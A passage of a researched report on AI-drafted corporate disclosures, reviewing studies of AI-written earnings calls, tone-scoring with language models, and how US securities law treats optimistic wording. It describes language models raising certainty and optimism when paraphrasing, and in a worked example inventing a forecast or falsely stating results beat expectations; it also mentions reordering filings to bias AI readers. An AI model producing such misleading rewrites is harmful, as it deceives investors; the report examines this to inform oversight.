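But the measure covers only AI use that a detector can find. A manager who wants a careless reader to miss bad news may write the difficult sentences personally or heavily edit an AI's suggestions, and either would leave little AI-like text. The finding is also an average, so some managers could still use AI to mislead. A more direct test would measure the abnormal tone of AI-assisted calls and check whether the companies' later earnings justified it.

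### How investors respond

The studies of market responses point in different directions.

| Study | Text | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *More Than Human* | Earnings calls | AI-written text goes with larger responses to earnings releases, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and smaller forecast errors |
| Irons | Earnings calls | Share returns follow the tone of AI-like text less closely than that of other text |
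| Ammann | Earnings calls | More similar language across companies goes with worse initial share-price reactions |
| Esade | Risk sections | More AI writing goes with less trading, weaker price reactions and slower adjustment |

Some of these findings are compatible. Investors could respond more to the earnings figures because a call explains them clearly, while paying less attention to how cheerful the call sounds. That would be sensible, because AI makes a cheerful tone easy to produce. However, Irons's result may instead arise because AI-like passages are all about equally upbeat, which would leave too little variation in tone to affect share prices much.

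The difference between calls and risk sections may come from what investors need from each. On a call, a clearer explanation helps them understand results they are already waiting for. In a risk section, they look for what has changed at that particular company. Redigolo and Marcarini found that AI-assisted risk sections were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised and less specific. AI could therefore remove useful information without making the text sound more positive.

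Smaller forecast errors are stronger evidence against harm, because a misleading tone should make forecasts worse. But clearer wording can hide the harm. For example, if it cut analysts' average error from 20 cents to 15 and unjustified optimism added 2, the error would still fall to 17 cents. *More Than Human* found greater benefits when the chief executive's own style was less clear or less consistent in tone, which suggests that clarity accounts for at least part of the improvement.

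*More Than Human* also argues that the benefits are causal, based on instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor, called an instrument, that changes how much AI a company uses but affects investors in no other way. Instruments are hard to find here, since whatever leads a company to adopt AI early may also change how it runs its business. Even a perfect instrument would show only the overall effect of AI drafting and could not separate the effect of tone from those of clarity, length and choice of content.

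Private investors may benefit least. In the risk-section study, more AI writing was associated with more trading by private investors. Esade suggests that professionals can turn to other sources, while private investors are more likely to take a polished document at face value. A student study described by CommPRO found that private investors searched for and discussed a company more when its MD&A was less negative and less uncertain than usual, but the study covered only 36 reports from four companies, so it is very weak evidence.

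### Language models as the only scorers

Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to measure deliberate tone management directly, as described in *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She had ChatGPT and Gemini give two scores, each from 0 to 5, to 80 MD&A sections that 20 large US companies published between 2021 and 2024. The first score measures how far a text seems designed for machine readers, based on features such as structured formatting and an impersonal tone. The second, AI-MEX, measures warning signs of manipulation, including vague aspirations and repeated positive words.

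The machine-reader scores rose steadily over the four years, and AI-MEX was significantly higher for companies with weak results. By 2024, more than 60% of the 20 companies (at least 13) scored high on both measures.

The link between AI-MEX and weak results is partly built into the score. One of its warning signs is positive language despite poor finances, which a profitable company can't show however much it exaggerates. Two equally positive reports will receive different scores if only one of the companies made a loss. To test whether struggling companies use more positive language, a researcher would have to score the tone without considering the finances, then compare the two.

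Bar-Hava treats agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini as a sign that the scores are robust, and disagreement as a useful warning of ambiguous language, so no pattern of answers could count against the method. The models may also agree because they share a bias, such as rating any well-organised report as machine-oriented. Neither model has access to a company's reasons for choosing its format, and the training data of both may include how these well-known companies later performed.

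The scores could still help a person decide which reports to read first. A researcher would need reports that experts had judged independently, and some whose drafting history is known, before using the scores to estimate how common manipulation is. Scoring reports from before 2018 would also show how high the models rate text that companies wrote without modern AI readers in mind.

### When the investor appears to be an AI

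*Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* (Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment in China that randomised whether questions to company managers appeared to come from an AI. The experiment used 2,734 online conferences between April and June 2025, in which investors could put written questions to a company's managers. Each company received four questions, about its current performance, its growth prospects, and the present and future of its industry. A computer assigned about half the companies to receive the questions in ordinary wording and the rest to receive them in a robotic style, with a tag such as "inquiry-001" and, where possible, a chatbot's profile picture.

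The registration lists managers' tone as a main outcome. It lists no results or paper, but results appeared in the abstract of an October 2025 seminar, *Talk to AI-Equipped Investors* (2025). Managers were 13% less likely to answer the AI-styled questions, and their answers were significantly less positive. Both effects were strongest for questions about current industry conditions. Investors waited to trade while the AI-styled questions were unanswered and reacted more strongly once the answers came.

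The researchers attribute part of the decline in answers to managers behaving less strategically, as they might if they expected an AI to check their claims. If so, AI readers could discourage unsupported optimism. But random assignment makes the two groups of companies alike only before managers decide whether to answer. If those who would have given the most cheerful answers ignored the AI, the average tone would fall even if no manager changed their wording. Both effects were strongest for the same question, which also fits this explanation. Managers may also have answered stiffly because the question was stiffly worded.

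The researchers filed the registration in September 2025, three months after the last conference, so they could have seen some of the data before choosing which outcomes to emphasise. This weakens the registration's protection against selective reporting.

Companies can also react to AI readers by saying less, as the lower response rate suggests. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* finds that companies whose disclosures were processed more heavily by AI reduced their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT's launch. A study that measures only the tone of published text would not detect this reduction.

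### Polishing or a deliberate change of tone

A company may publish prepared remarks that are more positive and less hedged than its draft whether it asked a model to make a poor quarter sound promising or only to improve the flow. Belem and colleagues found that models raise certainty more often than they lower it when they merely paraphrase, so the lower uncertainty in AI-like calls doesn't show that anyone asked for a more confident tone. Readers could tell the two requests apart if they had the prompt and the first draft, but companies rarely publish either.

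Researchers could estimate the effect of polishing by taking prepared remarks from calls held before chatbots, asking several current models to edit them without changing their tone, and measuring how much more positive they became. If the polished versions gained three positive words per thousand, while real AI-assisted remarks contained eight more per thousand than similar companies' human-written ones, polishing alone would not explain the other five. Those could come from deliberate requests for optimism, or from companies using AI when they have good news. The test would need to use the models and editing instructions that companies commonly use, which investor-relations staff could identify in a survey.

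Either kind of text can mislead investors. A small, unrequested increase in optimism across thousands of companies could do more damage than a few deliberate cases, unless investors learn to discount it. Irons's results are consistent with investors doing so but don't establish it.

The evidence fits ordinary drafting help with a bias towards optimism better than it fits widespread AI-assisted deception. The motives and forecast errors in *More Than Human* support this view, and the evidence that companies adjust their wording for software shows only that some would have a reason to go beyond drafting help. But the main studies of AI-written calls and risk sections use data that end in 2024, before companies such as ON Semiconductor described asking AI to write whole sections.

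## When securities law treats tone as misleading

US law rarely treats a cheerful tone as misleading by itself. A company risks liability when it states something false, implies a false basis for an opinion, or omits a fact that readers need to understand its statements. According to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), the SEC has no AI-specific disclosure rules for companies, so the ordinary tests apply whether a person or an AI drafted the text. A few narrower rules also cover adjectives and emphasis directly.

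### Falsity, materiality and intent

The main anti-fraud rule is Rule 10b-5, titled *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948) in the Code of Federal Regulations. It prohibits "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if doing so makes other statements misleading.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the total mix of information. KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026) traces this test to the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. An experiment measures how actual readers respond, so it can show that a rewrite misleads people on average even though no court would call the text misleading.

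Courts also require proof of intent under Rule 10b-5, because the statute behind the rule covers only fraud, though most accept severe recklessness as well. If AI wrote the report, a court would look at what the managers who approved the text knew. The instruction they gave the model could be important evidence. Investors never see it, but a plaintiff can demand it if the case reaches discovery.

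Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter because buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. It covers registration statements, which companies file before selling securities to the public. If a careless rewrite adds a false fact to one, the company can be liable even if nobody noticed the change.

### Puffery and opinions

Courts often excuse vague optimism as puffery, praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan contrasted "mere puffery" with a verifiable claim, such as a chief executive's statement that the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. By that standard, changing "a resilient quarter" to "our best quarter in five years" turns puffery into a factual claim.

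In Huang and colleagues' study, shares rose more after press releases with high abnormal tone, so some investors may respond to wording that courts applying this doctrine expect them to ignore. A court could answer that a reasonable investor compares the praise with the figures beside it, but that standard gives little protection to private investors, who seem to be the most exposed to misleading tone.

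Securities law protects statements of opinion more than statements of fact, but not completely. Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services for nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

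An opinion can create liability if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false supporting fact. "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution because we use a patented technology" is false if there is no such technology. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume the company made some meaningful legal inquiry, and they have cause to complain if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

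When a language model changes "we think" to "we are confident", the new sentence makes a different claim about the managers' state of mind. If the managers have serious doubts, that claim is false, although under *Omnicare* there is no liability for an opinion they didn't believe if it proves correct. Someone who knows what the managers think has to check every expression of belief that the model adds or strengthens.

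Whether an opinion is misleading also depends on the text around it. Proskauer, a law firm, quotes the Court's instruction to read opinions in light of nearby "hedges, disclaimers, and apparently conflicting information". A rewrite that keeps an opinion word for word but deletes the caveat after it can make the opinion misleading.

*Omnicare* interpreted Section 11. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* discusses the difficulty of applying the *Omnicare* standard to fraud claims under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5. Even if a court applies that standard, the plaintiff still has to prove intent.

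### Silence and half-truths

Leaving out bad news is not always fraud. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. Its shares fell 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined.

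In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission. An omission supports a claim only if it makes a statement a half-truth, meaning that the statement is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information. The SEC can still enforce its requirement that companies disclose known trends likely to affect their results materially.

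Suppose a company's report doesn't mention that two large customers have postponed orders. Under *Macquarie*, investors would have to point to a statement that the omission makes misleading. "Most of our customers ordered more this quarter" could be such a statement if the customers who ordered more were all small. Dropping a caveat while adding good news is therefore legally riskier than dropping the caveat alone, and an optimistic rewrite is likely to add statements of this kind.

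### Forecasts and the safe harbour

Since 1995, a safe harbour in the U.S. Code has protected companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements, including projections of revenue, plans for future operations and the assumptions behind them. The company is not liable if any one of these conditions holds:

- It identified the statement as forward-looking and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could change the outcome.
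- The statement was immaterial.
- The plaintiff cannot prove that the executive who made or approved it actually knew it was false or misleading.

Actual knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness. An executive who approves an AI-written forecast without checking it may be reckless, but the company could still defeat a private lawsuit because the executive didn't know the forecast was unfounded.

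On an earnings call, an executive can gain legal protection for a forecast by saying that it is forward-looking, that results may differ materially, and that a readily available document lists the reasons. An optimistic rewrite of the prepared remarks could leave this protection intact, because the detailed warnings are in the other document.

The safe harbour does not apply to initial public offerings, tender offers or the financial statements themselves, and it does not stop the SEC from suing. It also does not cover claims about the present. One of Matera's published rewrites turned a forecast into a claim that a product was "already exceeding expectations". A company that made this change would alter a fact and lose the protection for forecasts.

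Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable risk to qualify. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes Atkins's suggestion to put risks common to all industries in a general repository. Atkins was still considering cuts to risk disclosures in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026).

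### Four rewrites of one passage

Suppose a company's draft of a routine earnings release says, "Revenue was $480 million, down 4% from a year ago and in line with our expectations. Two large customers postponed orders, which may arrive in the second half." The table shows four changes a language model might make to the draft.

| Change | New wording | Likely lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective added | "a resilient $480 million" | Yes |
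| Hedge removed | "which will arrive in the second half" | Usually, with good cautionary language |
| Forecast added | "We expect revenue to grow 6% next year" | Yes, if managers believe it and have a basis for it |
| Result changed | "above our expectations" | No |

"Resilient" is puffery, and the same sentence reports the fall in revenue. The rewrite still does not meet the standard of information equivalence, but the law does not require it to.

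Changing "may" to "will" would fail an experimenter's fact check, but it is often legal because the sentence is still a forecast. Whether it is legal depends on what managers know. If both customers have confirmed new dates, "will" is reasonable. If one of them has threatened to cancel, a general warning that "customers may delay orders" is hardly a meaningful caution, and the executive who approved the sentence may have known it was misleading.

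The added forecast is riskier than it looks when a model invents it. A company that writes "We expect" asserts that its managers hold this view, and investors can fairly assume that some analysis supports it. A manager can largely solve the problem by checking the sentence against the company's own projections and agreeing with it, but not by approving it merely because it sounds good. The safe harbour might still defeat a private lawsuit, but the SEC could act.

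"Above our expectations" is a false statement about past results, and the company's own budget would prove it. Cautionary language about the future cannot excuse it. The change is probably material because investors care whether a company beat expectations. The managers who approved the release would struggle to claim ignorance of their own budget. A court might still find the change immaterial if readers could see the original forecast and the result side by side.

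### Rules that already cover wording

US companies often publish adjusted profits, which leave out certain costs, alongside figures calculated under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). SEC rules require companies to give the closest GAAP figure equal or greater prominence in filings and earnings releases. In *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), SEC staff explain that a company can break this rule by calling an adjusted figure, for example, "record performance" or "exceptional" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP figure.

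For example, a release might state that "operating profit was $41 million" and then announce "record adjusted operating profit of $62 million". That order is correct, since the staff also object when the adjusted figure comes first. Both figures and the word "record" may be accurate, but the release comments only on the flattering figure. Saying just as prominently that operating profit was the lowest in three years would probably fix the problem. A check for false claims would not catch it, so anyone using AI to draft a release needs a separate check for this rule.

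The same guidance covers words that minimise a cost. A company that removes a charge from its adjusted profit cannot call the charge "non-recurring, infrequent or unusual" if a similar one occurred in the past two years or is reasonably likely within the next two. If a model adds "one-off" and makes the text more reassuring, the company could breach this rule even though no number has changed.

The staff last revised this guidance in December 2022 and continue to apply it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season* reports that the staff still object, in letters to companies, to undue prominence for adjusted figures. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Updates CFI Guidance* (2026) lists new staff interpretations for April to August, all on other subjects.

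SEC rules also limit selective forecasting. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), projecting only favourable items is generally misleading, as is projecting sales without any measure of income.

Standards outside the United States apply to the balance of a whole report. The UK Corporate Governance Code asks directors to state that they consider the annual report, taken as a whole, to be fair, balanced and understandable. The 2024 edition kept this provision, though a company may depart from the Code if it explains why. The International Accounting Standards Board's guidance on management commentary, revised in 2025, also calls for neutrality, but it is mandatory only where a national regulator requires it. An AI rewrite that makes hundreds of sentences slightly more positive could fail a test of overall balance even if every sentence would be lawful in the United States.

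### Optimistic language and shareholder lawsuits

Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman (2011), in *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation*, measured tone with both general-purpose and specialised word lists. They found that plaintiffs targeted the more optimistic statements, and that the earnings announcements of sued companies were unusually optimistic compared with those of similar companies. They concluded that managing tone could be "a straightforward means of reducing litigation risk" (quoted in The D&O Diary, *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements*, 2012).

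That advice goes further than the evidence. Shareholders usually sue after a share price has collapsed, and their lawyers then search for statements that look bad in hindsight, which tend to be optimistic. The comparison between companies is more informative, but a company that hides bad news may both write more cheerfully and get sued for hiding it. Toning down its language would not stop it from being sued for hiding the news. Being sued also doesn't mean that a company broke the law, since courts dismiss many claims because they consider the optimistic statements puffery.

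### Regulating tone

Keren Bar-Hava, who devised the AI scoring method for MD&A sections, calls unregulated tone a "blind spot" and has argued that regulators should treat tone as "a material disclosure element". The study behind this proposal, described in a 2025 post on The D&O Diary, covered 108 MD&A sections from 27 large US companies. Positive tone rose between 2021 and 2024 even when financial performance declined, words such as "might" and "could" became less common, and the most positive reports often came from the worst performers.

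Bar-Hava's later proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is more modest and includes no new legislation. Regulators would use AI scores to choose which reports to examine, particularly those from struggling companies, and would hold companies accountable when tone and performance measures don't match.

Using tone scores to select reports for review is sensible, but legal limits on tone would be much harder to justify. Rule 10b-5 prohibits misleading statements of material fact, and tone by itself is not a fact. A regulator would also need a benchmark for normal tone. Huang and colleagues' model left nearly all the variation in tone unexplained, so a rule based on a similar model would often penalise companies for their writing habits. Companies could also learn to satisfy the regulator's scoring program. Managers with good private information might stop sounding positive, and investors would then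 lose a useful signal.

The current SEC is also moving towards requiring less disclosure. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins argues that the existing rules already produce a lot of immaterial information. Requiring companies to measure or explain their tone would add to it.

Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago told Bloomberg Government that the SEC should pay more attention to how managers try to bias disclosures for AI readers. In his class, some students reorder a filing's paragraphs, without rewriting them, to get a more favourable response from a model, and others try to undo the bias. Reordering leaves every statement true and complete, so it would be hard to challenge as a half-truth.

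The existing enforcement cases that KJK describes are about "AI washing", or false claims about AI products, rather than the tone of reports drafted by AI. In April 2025, for example, the SEC and the Department of Justice charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that overseas workers were making by hand.

Courts may first face this question in private lawsuits. The D&O Diary, commenting on Bar-Hava's study, expects plaintiffs' lawyers to scrutinise overly optimistic MD&A sections from companies that later report setbacks, perhaps using AI tools. It suggests that insurers covering directors and officers against such lawsuits could analyse tone before offering a policy. The securities lawyer Dave Lynn, in *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025), thinks that only plaintiffs' lawyers and the SEC's enforcement lawyers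 could welcome disclosures written by AI for AI readers.
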